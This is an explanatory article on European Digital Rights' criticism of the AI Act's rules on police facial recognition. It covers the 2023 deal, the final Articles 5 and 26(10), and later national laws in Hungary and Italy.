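# European Digital Rights on the biometric surveillance rules in the December 2023 AI Act deal

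## What EDRi said when the deal was reached

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member state governments and the European Commission agreed on its main rules on 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks. They argued longest over biometric surveillance, particularly whether police may use cameras and software to recognise people by their faces in public. Lawmakers presented the outcome as a ban with narrow exceptions. But the next day Ella Jakubowska, a senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), wrote in its press release *EU AI Act* (2023) that the law had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc", for the first time in the EU.

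### EDRi and its campaign

EDRi is an advocacy network that, according to its *Our Network*, brings together more than 50 non-governmental organisations, along with academics and other experts. Access Now and Bits of Freedom are members, and Amnesty International is an observer.

EDRi worked on facial recognition mainly through Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that twelve European groups launched in November 2020 (EPIC, *#ReclaimYourFace*, 2020). The campaign opposed "biometric mass surveillance", EDRi's term for untargeted or arbitrarily targeted surveillance of people through their faces, gait or other bodily features. The Act does not use this term. In January 2021 the European Commission (2021) registered the campaign's European citizens' initiative, a formal petition asking the Commission to propose a law against such practices.

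The petition needed a million signatures from at least seven countries within a year, according to Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092. The campaign had far more success with the European Parliament. In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), Jakubowska called Parliament's June 2023 vote the campaign's biggest achievement to date and wrote that Parliament had "listened closely to all of our demands".

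### What the negotiators were arguing about

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member state governments, must adopt an identical text before an EU law of this kind can pass. They usually settle the text in trilogues, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) defines as informal three-way meetings between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. These closed meetings first produce a political agreement on the main points, which officials then turn into legal text. So on 9 December 2023, EDRi and everyone else outside the room were reacting to press statements.

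The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits practices in the top class. High-risk systems, one class down, are lawful, but their makers and users have duties such as documentation and human oversight. Much of the dispute over biometrics was about which practices belonged in which class.

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The European Commission's slides on the original proposal, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, distinguish this from identity checks at a border gate or in a police station, which the Commission left outside the rules. RBI is live ("real-time" in the Act) when capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay, and retrospective ("post") otherwise. The European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* relays an example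 from Daniel Leufer of Access Now: a live system can identify a person standing in a train station now, while a retrospective one can establish that the same person visited a bank and a supermarket yesterday.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned police from using live RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes: finding specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police would also need a national law allowing it and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. EDRi thought these rules were far too loose, objecting that the list of offences would have justified cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants.

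The governments kept the exceptions. In the announcement of their common position, Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022), they described their changes as clarifying the purposes for which police should "exceptionally" have live RBI, and they excluded national security from the Act altogether. EDRi read the changes as widening the exceptions and weakening the safeguards. An AlgorithmWatch analysis, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*, supports at least part of that reading: the Council's version let police use live RBI against threats to health as well as to life and safety.

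On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted for a full ban on live RBI in public, with no exceptions for police. Pingen (2023) records in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that it also voted to ban retrospective RBI, except for police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation.

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Governments, 2022–23 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police in public | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with broader exceptions | Full ban |
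| Retrospective RBI | High-risk | No ban | Ban, except for police in serious cases with a judge's authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people, as a rule | Duty to inform people, as a rule | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |
| Categorising people by sensitive traits such as race | Duty to inform people, except in law enforcement | Exceptions for police sought in the final talks | Ban |

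Support for Parliament's position was weaker than the table suggests. Parliament adopted the Act as a whole by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, but EDRi counted majorities of only between 38 and 94 votes on the separate biometric votes. The centre-right European People's Party had tabled an amendment to let police use live RBI to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). Parliament rejected it, but six months later its negotiators accepted exceptions for much the same three purposes.

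### The warnings before the deal

By November 2023, Jakubowska expected something like this. Brussels media were reporting that Parliament was considering "narrow" exceptions, and she replied in a Euronews opinion article, *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*. Her main argument was that permitting even a little biometric mass surveillance would inevitably lead to much more.

She gave several reasons, some stronger than others. One was that Serbia's government had twice tried to use the exceptions in the Commission's draft to legalise thousands of Huawei facial recognition cameras. The example shows that a government can borrow the wording of EU exceptions for a sweeping scheme. But these were only attempts, and Serbia is outside the EU, so they are not evidence that such a scheme would survive in a member state bound by the whole Act.

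Her argument about how the technology works is harder to answer. A live system can find one suspect in a crowd only by scanning everyone in it. A short list of crimes or a court order can limit when and where police switch the system on, but not whom it scans once it is on. Jakubowska added that the cameras and processors have to be in place before any emergency, ready for use "at the press of a button". Those who accept narrow exceptions are in effect relying on authorisation rules to keep the systems mostly switched off. She did not believe the rules would do so, and predicted that authorities would use the exceptions to justify near-permanent surveillance.

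In a second Euronews article, *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI*, published on 4 December, Jakubowska (2023) pointed out how little the original draft prohibited. The ban covered only systems used live, at a distance, by police and in public. She wrote that it no longer applied if the matching was delayed by an hour or done by an administrative authority. She is right about other authorities as far as the Act goes, though data protection law would still bind them. Her point about the hour is less certain, because the Commission's definition of live RBI included "limited short delays" to prevent this kind of evasion, but did not specify how long a short delay could be.

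She also accused at least 26 of the 27 governments of stonewalling Parliament. That is hard to reconcile with EDRi's account from June, in which Austria and Germany had openly disagreed with the Council's plans for wide use. However, she was right about the general direction of the pressure. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, later used internal documents to report that governments had lobbied successfully for the freedom to surveil people in public spaces.

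The final trilogue opened on 6 December. After about 22 hours, the negotiators had reportedly agreed on rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, but not on what police would be prohibited from doing. Eunews (2023) reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position almost entirely, including exceptions that would let police profile people biometrically by race, politics or religion where there was a link to a specific threat.

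While the talks continued, 70 organisations, including EDRi, and 34 experts sent the negotiators an open letter, published in full in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). The experts included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. "No AI Act deal can be worth legitimising digital tools of oppression," the signatories wrote. They objected to mass biometric surveillance in public, AI "lie detectors" in policing and migration, a blanket exemption for national security, and the export of systems banned in the EU.

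Before the deal, the signatories argued that the governments' demands would lead the Act to legalise or legitimise police surveillance. EDRi made the same criticism of the compromise, in milder words.

### The press release of 9 December

EDRi's press release, subtitled "Deal reached, but too soon to celebrate", is more measured than the letter. On biometrics, it mixes concessions, complaints and open questions.

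EDRi itself used the word "ban" for live facial recognition, then listed the exceptions for certain victims, for suspects and for the prevention of terror attacks. It acknowledged that the conditions were narrower than the governments had wanted, but objected that they still "create a path" to dangerous and discriminatory uses and to mass surveillance. Its release did not mention the requirement of prior judicial authorisation or the limits on time and place, both of which Parliament had advertised in its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The deal's defenders relied most on these features.

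EDRi reported that retrospective searches would be restricted to suspects of serious crime, but noted that nobody had yet defined "serious". Campaigners later complained in La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the negotiators' "technical" follow-up talks had severely weakened this limit.

EDRi's sharpest criticism was about emotion recognition, software that infers feelings or intentions from a face or voice. The negotiators had banned it in workplaces and schools, but EDRi called it illogical to leave out policing, border control and migration, where it considered the harm greatest. EDRi referred only to a "purported ban" on biometric categorisation, which uses bodily data to sort people by traits such as race, and said it was still unclear whether the ban would be meaningful.

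EDRi's remaining points concerned high-risk systems of all kinds. It welcomed two limited safeguards: a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment and some public transparency about where such systems are used. But it criticised the deal for letting developers decide that their own systems are not high-risk, and for including exemptions for police, migration and national security authorities. It called this "a major loss for public oversight".

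Two quotations accompanied the list. Sarah Chander, also a senior policy adviser, acknowledged some limited gains but expected the Act to be "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Jakubowska said Parliament had "fought hard to limit the damage" but called the package on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm". She wrote of steps towards legalising live facial recognition, which is a weaker claim than saying the Act legalises it.

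The release omits one biometric measure that the negotiators had agreed on, a ban on the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage to build recognition databases. The American company Clearview AI had become notorious for this method. In its slides, the Commission had placed comparisons like Clearview's outside the proposed regulation. Parliament added the ban in June, and the negotiators kept it in the trilogue.

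On social media the same day, Jakubowska's tone was more mixed than in the release. She counted the ban on mass scraping of faces as a win and wrote that it would strengthen the position of data protection authorities that already considered the practice unlawful, though she asked why it didn't cover other biometric data. The limit on retrospective searches pleasantly surprised her because her expectations had been very low, and she thought it might improve on existing practice if the wording stayed the same. She congratulated Parliament's negotiators and their advisers, and considered it a victory in itself that the governments had not got everything they asked for.

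She also raised points that the release had left out or barely mentioned. She feared that countries such as France would use the national security exemption to keep using prohibited biometric systems. Companies would apparently still be free to export banned systems. The negotiators had said very little about whether police and migration authorities would have to disclose their biometric systems, and she suspected they would not. She was also waiting to learn whether police could start a live search before seeking authorisation. Parliament's lead negotiators had seemed to rule that out at their press conference, and she hoped they were right.

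### What the press made of it

Reuters relied only on the release for EDRi's view. Its story, which ran as Cyprus Mail's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* (2023), quoted two of Jakubowska's sentences word for word and introduced EDRi as "equally critical" after a complaint from the business group DigitalEurope. The pairing is a little misleading, because DigitalEurope objected to new burdens on companies that build foundation models, while EDRi wanted more rules for police. *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, a Fortune newsletter (Meyer, 2023), also presented lobbyists and activists as both dissatisfied. It dropped EDRi's hedge as well, turning "taken steps to legalise" into a concern that the EU "is legalizing" the technology.

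An early version of The Washington Post's report, which ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *EU reaches deal on landmark AI bill, racing ahead of US* (2023), quoted the open letter without naming EDRi. A later version, republished by Data Center Knowledge, added a comment from Jakubowska that is not in the release. She said that some safeguards had been won, but that the Act "will no doubt leave a bitter taste in human rights advocates' mouths". Common Dreams (2023), an American progressive site, then quoted only the half about safeguards, in a story otherwise devoted to the deal's failures. The same story quoted a harsher critic than EDRi, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty, who said that the three institutions had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance".

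The European AI & Society Fund's list of EDRi's press appearances also includes a Politico story, *EU's AI talks sputter over intrusive security loopholes*, whose headline dates from when the talks were still stalled.

Only one outlet got a new argument from EDRi. Context's *What does the EU's AI act mean for human rights?*, from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that rights groups saw the deal as a step forward but considered the exemptions for police and border control ripe for abuse. Jakubowska told its reporter that governments around the world call journalists, human rights defenders and "teenage climate activists" terrorists. On this view, an exception for preventing terrorist attacks is only as narrow as the authorities' definition of terrorism.

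## Live facial recognition: a ban or a legalisation?

The EU published the final Act in the summer of 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act bans live facial recognition by police but allows exceptions, so the dispute over whether it amounts to a ban or a legalisation has continued.

### How the ban works

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using live RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

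- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of a listed offence, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence.

Annex II lists sixteen offences. Most are grave crimes such as terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, but the list also includes drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, one year more than in the Commission's draft. EDRi's guide for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), describes this as a minimum sentence of four years, which would be a much stricter test. Under the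 Act, a suspect who is likely to receive a short sentence can still qualify if the maximum for the offence is four years or more.

Police must meet further conditions under Article 5(2). They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", and must weigh the harm they expect if they don't use it against the consequences of using it for everyone affected. The use must be limited in time, area and the people sought. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. Article 5(3) requires a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use in advance, based on objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate.

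In December 2023, Jakubowska hoped that police would have to seek authorisation before starting a live search. The final Act lets them start without it in urgent cases, provided that they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. But Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so the scanning may last longer than a day before anyone outside the police has approved it. In urgent cases, police may also register the system late. According to EDRi's guide, they may skip the prior impact assessment too, but Article 5(2) lets them delay only the registration.

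Under Article 5(5), police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a national law authorising them, and the state must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days. A state can adopt all, some or none of the three exceptions and can shorten the list of offences, but it cannot add purposes of its own. EDRi therefore calls the Act "a ceiling, not a floor", and its guide urges campaigners to seek full national bans, particularly in Austria and Germany.

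Under Articles 5(4), 5(6) and 5(7), police must notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on aggregated figures. EDRi objects that the notifications omit "sensitive operational data" and come after each use, which could make abuse hard to detect.

The ban would be limited even without its exceptions. There is an exemption for national security, and EDRi points out that borders and migration detention centres do not count as publicly accessible spaces. The ban also doesn't apply to companies, which are subject to data protection law instead.

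### Legalising or legitimising

EDRi argues that the Act's exceptions, which set conditions for live facial recognition, could make the law a "blueprint" for biometric mass surveillance. A government that wants the technology no longer has to devise its own justification, because EU law provides a list of acceptable purposes and a procedure. EDRi concludes that no safeguard can solve the basic problem, based on this argument and Jakubowska's two earlier points that the equipment stays in place and that searches scan everyone.

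The point about scanning would hold even if the software never made a mistake, so it does not depend on the London pilots cited in EDRi's guide, in which, by its account, the systems were accurate only about 19% of the time. The point about equipment is a prediction about how police forces and governments behave. The guide itself offers a counterargument: permanent recognition cameras are hard to justify under exceptions for specific threats, which are by definition limited in time.

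EDRi's December 2023 press release said the Act had "taken steps to legalise" live facial recognition. Its May 2024 guide said the Act's exceptions "may pave the way to legitimise" such systems. The later wording is slightly weaker, since a law can make a practice seem acceptable without permitting it. But the guide also calls the Act a "potentially dystopian step towards legalising" the technology, so EDRi had not abandoned its original claim.

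The deal's defenders described it differently. "We succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance," Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who worked on the Act in Parliament, told Reuters (2023). She admitted in the same statement that a complete ban had been impossible against the "massive headwind" from the member states. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, made the weaker and more defensible claim that Parliament had restricted these systems.

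Part of this disagreement is about what "targeted" means. A court-approved search for one kidnapper in one station is targeted in the sense that the police are looking for one person, but the cameras scan everyone who passes. EDRi's guide defines targeting by who is scanned when it cites the Italian data protection authority's view that live RBI in public spaces can never be targeted.

The defenders have a stronger legal argument that the Act authorises no police use. Recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble, states that the Act is not intended to provide the legal basis for processing personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive. EDRi's guide for campaigners accepts the practical consequence, that police use of live facial recognition in public is always illegal without a national law that complies with the Act, and counts this as a win.

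Whether the Act legalised anything therefore depends on whether one compares it with the previous law or with the full ban that Parliament had wanted. The Law Enforcement Directive never expressly prohibited live facial recognition, as EDRi also acknowledges. Its Article 10 allows police to process biometric data where this is strictly necessary and the law provides safeguards. Before the Act, a government could have passed a law allowing live facial recognition for purposes of its own choosing and tried to defend it in court as strictly necessary. Now it can choose only from the three purposes in Article 5 of the Act. The Act is stricter than the previous law, but it leaves governments an option that Parliament's ban would have removed.

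Yet recital 38 also gives some support to EDRi's fear that the exceptions would legitimise live RBI. It gives the Act's rules on live RBI precedence over Article 10 of the directive. EDRi hopes to use the directive to challenge national laws that authorise live RBI, partly because it knows of no EU data protection authority that has expressly allowed police to use it. But a government whose law copies the Act's exceptions could reply that the EU legislature has already decided when such use may be necessary.

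The reply would not settle the matter, because such a law must still comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Mitja Gialuz, a professor of criminal procedure at the University of Genoa, made this point to the Italian parliament, citing *Glukhin v. Russia* (Gialuz, 2026). In that 2023 judgment, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition against a man exercising his freedom of expression. By his reading, the court requires a legal basis of good quality and a particularly high level of justification for live systems.

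### Could arrest warrants justify permanent surveillance?

Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, went further than EDRi. Citing a leaked text of the Act, he said that over 6,000 people were wanted on European arrest warrants for the listed offences. He concluded in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that "any public space in Europe can therefore be placed under permanent biometric mass surveillance."

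Breyer's inference would hold only if it were enough that a wanted person might be anywhere, but the Act requires more. An authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary in a particular area for a limited time. A judge in Lyon cannot tell from a warrant alone whether the suspect is there. EDRi's guide also interprets the exception in a way that rules out Breyer's inference, since it says police may not search for a suspect in a particular area without very strong grounds to believe the suspect is there.

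His number still matters, though, because six thousand people spread evenly over 27 countries would be about 220 per country, and the Act sets no maximum duration for a search. If a national law capped each authorisation at 30 days, thirteen suspects credibly linked in turn to the same large railway station would be enough to keep its cameras scanning for a year. Such a sequence is unlikely, but the list of offences doesn't rule it out. The protection depends on how much evidence of a suspect's whereabouts the authorising body demands, and on whether it considers the searches already approved for the same place.

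### Hungary's law on Pride

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to let police ban Pride marches in the name of child protection and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. EDRi and other rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act and called on the Commission to intervene. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban.

The case confirms EDRi's fear that governments will use the technology on demonstrators, but it is weak evidence that the Act's exceptions led them to do so. Attending a banned march is a minor offence punishable by a fine, so it falls far below the four-year threshold, and it is not on the Act's list. If Hungarian police identified marchers live, no exception would apply, and EDRi could rely on the ban it considered too weak.

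It is harder to say whether the identification would be live. Hungarian police can send images for comparison with official photographs, and the ban on live RBI applies only if the comparison happens without significant delay. Otherwise, the looser rules for recorded footage apply. The difference may hardly matter to someone deciding whether to join a march, since they would be fined either way.

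### Italy's police decree

Italy is a better test of EDRi's prediction because its government presented its law as implementing the Act. The draft, printed in the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), went to parliament on 24 June 2026. Ministers approved an amended version on 4 August. The decree appeared in the official gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, and its rules have applied since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

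Article 8 permits live RBI to prevent specific threats and to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes the procedure in the version of 4 August. Senior police commanders apply to the public prosecutor in the district capital. The authorisation must name the area and the people sought, and it lasts for at most fifteen days but can be extended by another fifteen. Police may compare faces only with a database created for the purpose. Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains that the published decree also allows live searches for suspects in offences listed by EU law and for some fugitives. Italy has therefore used all three of the Act's exceptions.

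These limits are tighter than the Act requires in at least one respect, because they set a fixed maximum period. Gialuz was more worried about who grants the authorisation. In his evidence on the June draft, he noted that EU case law on access to communications data requires review by a body independent of the investigation, and that this had ruled out prosecutors who direct investigations. He accepted that a prosecutor deciding under Article 8 is in a slightly different position. But prosecutors also depend on the same police chiefs for investigative staff, and he thought a judge would be more impartial.

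The urgency rule troubled Gialuz more. A separate article on criminal investigations in the draft let police activate live RBI themselves if they could not wait even for the prosecutor. He thought this probably complied with the Act but risked violating the Italian constitution, because police may not start a wiretap on their own authority even in an emergency. The draft had turned what the Act presents as an exception into a power that Italian police do not have for wiretaps, which is close to what EDRi meant by a blueprint. Gialuz did not oppose the decree as a whole, though, and considered it a step forward that biometric identification would have a legal basis.

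Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026) reported that the August amendments added a double check by prosecutor and judge but kept the basic structure. The extent of this check is unclear because, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, the approved Article 8 still leaves the decision to the prosecutor.

The data protection authority, whose views EDRi had cited against live RBI, endorsed the draft on 14 July, subject to conditions. Under Article 8, police who use the system without a valid authorisation must stop immediately and delete everything except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The authority warned that such a vague exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards, and one of its conditions was that the law define it. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the version of 4 August referred only to the general decree on police data and did not list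 the cases in which police could keep the images.

Article 10 caused most of the controversy, although it does not concern live identification. In the June draft, cameras could collect the biometric data of everyone entering places or events with public order and security needs, such as stadiums, stations or squares during demonstrations. Police would store the data locally for seven days and could run facial recognition on it if someone committed an offence. According to Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, the government argued that collection and recognition were separate stages, and that biometric processing would begin only after a crime. The data protection authority wanted the text to state this explicitly and found the definition of the places too broad.

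Gialuz called Article 10 the most problematic provision in the draft. It would have created an archive of faces, times and places for people under no suspicion, which police could have searched after any offence, however minor. He thought this hard to reconcile with recital 95 of the Act, which opposes indiscriminate surveillance, and with the Charter's requirement of proportionality. Because the draft covered places as well as events, it could also have made collection permanent at a railway station. He also found that the draft lacked the authorisation procedure that Article 26(10) of the Act requires for searches of recorded footage.

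At the end of July, asked about Italy, a Commission spokesperson called the Act's rule on live identification "a clear prohibition" with strictly limited exceptions. The spokesperson said the Commission did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, said the Italian decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data "contrary to the spirit of European legislation". The Italian government replied that it would continue to respect EU law, and amended the decree within days.

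The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised "no Big Brother" and no mass filing of citizens, citing a ban on databases scraped from the web and a rule against adverse decisions based solely on a facial recognition match. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, replied that storing the faces of everyone at a public event creates a mass biometric database wherever the images come from. The August amendments ruled out permanent biometric archives and required images to be deleted after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The amendments still allowed storage for those seven days. Studio Cataldi reports that the published decree also allows police to link face images from certain places and events to the identity details on people's tickets.

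Much of EDRi's prediction has come true in Italy. In May 2024 EDRi could still write in its guide that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. Little more than two years later, Italy had done so with a law that, in Magenta's judgement, essentially repeats the Act's exceptions for live use. The same decree created a broader system for recording people who are not under suspicion. But the Act gave the Commission and Italian critics a standard to hold the government to, and the government changed its draft after they objected. This is some evidence for the defenders' view that the Act's limits have force, although the changes left the main powers in place.

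It is too early to know how Italian police will use these powers. On 1 October, McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, referred to a "deployment". The new rules had taken effect the day before, but that does not establish that police had begun scanning crowds. According to Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, the Commission was due to assess the decree formally in September, and the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. EDRi's guide had counted on those duties, including checks of biometric systems by outside bodies, to apply from 2026 and give campaigners another way to challenge unlawful use. They will now begin more than a year after Italian police received their new powers.

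## Searches of recorded footage: a limit weakened within weeks

Police can also run facial recognition on recorded footage. EDRi had understood from the December deal that police could use retrospective RBI only to find suspects of serious crime, though "serious crime" was still undefined. The European Parliament likewise announced that police would use it "strictly in the targeted search" of people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Galaxus' *EU*, an article in an online retailer's magazine, pointed out that the Council's announcement did not mention this limit.

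### How the text changed

The Council, then under Spain's presidency, had drafted the full legal text by 22 December, two weeks after the deal. The draft contained looser rules on retrospective searches, according to a Politico report summarised in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Svenja Hahn, the German liberal who had claimed in December that Parliament had prevented biometric mass surveillance, protested that the negotiators had never agreed to these changes and called the text an "attack on civil rights". By 12 January, her party, the FDP, opposed the text's provisions on biometric recognition in public spaces, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024).

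According to Galaxus, the draft that the Council presidency presented in January no longer listed the offences that could justify a retrospective search, and required only some connection to a crime. Under this draft, police could wait up to 48 hours before seeking authorisation, and in some cases did not need it.

Hahn told the German news site netzpolitik.org that the draft did not make clear when a search counted as retrospective. A delay of a few minutes might be enough, making the search hard to distinguish from a live one. She also warned that police could now use facial recognition to pursue even minor administrative offences. Jakubowska added that they could use it for offences that exist only in some countries, such as abortion in Poland.

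Jakubowska's example still applies to the final Act, which refers to a "criminal offence" without specifying which offences count. Each country's criminal code therefore determines what police may search for, and a government that creates a new crime also extends the use of facial recognition. Hahn's example fits the final wording less well, since an administrative offence is not normally a criminal one. Breyer gave examples closer to everyday policing, saying that cities could use recordings to drive out homeless people for trespassing and that police could use them to prosecute graffiti sprayers for damaging property.

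EDRi's campaign coalition, Reclaim Your Face, responded with a statement that Pressenza dates to 18 January 2024. In the version published by La Quadrature du Net, the coalition wrote that the limit on retrospective facial recognition had been one of the few safeguards to survive the negotiations, and that technical talks had since "gutted" it. It added that the Spanish negotiators had promised no substantive changes after 8 December.

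The coalition somewhat overstated what Parliament had lost. It described the original limit as covering "serious cross-border crimes", which would have excluded most murders, but in December Parliament and EDRi had both referred only to serious crime.

The coalition also said France was "reportedly" leading the push, with the Paris Olympics approaching. The documents that Maggiore and colleagues obtained make this plausible but do not confirm it. They show France insisting in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". A year later, France and seven other governments pressed for a longer list of offences that would justify live RBI. But the published findings include nothing on who removed the serious-crime limit from the rules on recorded footage.

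The protests did not restore the limit. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reported that the member states approved the text in early February. The Commission reminded them that they could adopt stricter rules of their own.

### What Article 26(10) requires

The final rule is in Article 26(10), among the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems rather than among the Act's prohibitions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police making a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They can request it in advance, or "without undue delay" and within 48 hours.

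In the summary above the text, the European Commission says police must obtain authorisation within 48 hours, but the article itself only requires them to request it by then. Unlike in a live search, police can start without authorisation even if they haven't shown that the case is urgent. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that objective and verifiable facts link the identification directly to the offence. For example, if a shop camera films a burglar whom nobody recognises, police can compare the burglar's face with their arrest photographs without authorisation. If they identify someone and then want to search a railway station's recordings for that person, they need authorisation. The exemption is important because comparing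 an unknown face with a police database is a basic use of the technology.

The article also forbids police to use retrospective RBI "in an untargeted way, without any link" to one of the following:

- a criminal offence or criminal proceedings;
- a genuine threat of an offence, whether present or foreseeable;
- the search for a specific missing person.

Police could argue that, under this wording, any such link makes a search lawful, so one broken window would justify identifying everybody at a demonstration. Critics of the January draft had a similar fear, that even a foreseeable offence might be enough. A court could instead rely on another sentence in the article, which limits each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Under that limit, police could rarely justify identifying a whole crowd.

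Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because the software found a match. They must document each use in the police file and show that record to the data protection and market surveillance authorities on request. They must also send these authorities annual reports, which can combine several deployments. They may leave sensitive operational data out of both the records they show and the reports.

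### Is "gutted" fair?

| | Parliament's announcement, December 2023 | Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Serious crime | Any criminal offence |
| Who police may look for | People suspected or convicted | Also missing people, and people linked to a threat or to criminal proceedings |
| Authorisation | From a court, in advance | From a court or administrative authority; police may request it up to 48 hours late, and need none for a first identification |
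| Untargeted searches | Excluded | Forbidden where there is no link to an offence, proceedings, a threat or a missing person |
| Decisions based only on a match | Not mentioned | Forbidden if they harm someone's legal position |
| Annual reports | Not mentioned | Required |

The comparison on authorisation is the least certain, because Parliament promised "prior judicial authorisation" in a sentence about RBI in general and may have meant only live searches.

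The change to the offences is clear and justifies the coalition's word. The limit to serious crime was the only part of the promise that restricted which crimes police could investigate this way, and it was removed entirely. The coalition was less accurate in warning that a "vague link" to the threat of a crime could be enough. The Act requires the threat to be genuine, though the word "foreseeable" gives the police a lot of discretion.

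The Commission's 2021 draft had only classed retrospective systems as high-risk. Beyond that, Parliament still gained an outside check on many searches and a rule against relying on the software alone, so "gutted" would be too strong a word for the article as a whole.

### Postponed to December 2027

Police do not have to follow Article 26(10) yet. It is in Chapter III, Section 3 of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include retrospective RBI systems. The regulation makes no exception for Article 26(10), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same date for the whole article.

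EU legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. These are reasons to give manufacturers more time, but they hardly explain why police need another sixteen months before they have to ask a court for permission.

Some police forces will have even longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the rules for high-risk systems cover a system already in service before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a model came onto the market. So a police force could apparently buy an existing product in 2028 and, if its design stayed the same, use it for two more years without following Article 26(10).

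The delay follows from where the negotiators put the rule. Parliament had wanted it among the Act's prohibitions, the first of which have applied since February 2025. The negotiators made it a duty on users of high-risk systems instead, so the ban on untargeted searches will start almost three years later. Until then, Article 26(10) does not restrict Hungarian police who identify Pride marchers from recorded images, or Italian police who search the faces they have stored for seven days.

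### Do police need a new national law?

EDRi wrote in its May 2024 guide that member states could use retrospective RBI only once they had updated their laws to meet the Act's conditions, so police use was "de-facto banned until that point". If this is correct, the delay is much less important.

The Act does not support this. Article 5(5) allows live RBI only if national law authorises it, but Article 26(10) has no such condition. It merely allows member states to pass stricter laws.

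EDRi would have had a stronger argument under the Law Enforcement Directive. Besides strict necessity and safeguards, Article 10 of the directive requires that EU or national law authorise the processing, as DATUREX's *Recital 94* explains. The AI Act's rules take precedence over Article 10 only for live RBI. The European Commission's *Recital 39* confirms that police must still meet all of Article 10's requirements for retrospective searches. A government therefore can't answer a challenge by showing that its police comply with the AI Act, but an existing national law may suffice if it is precise enough.

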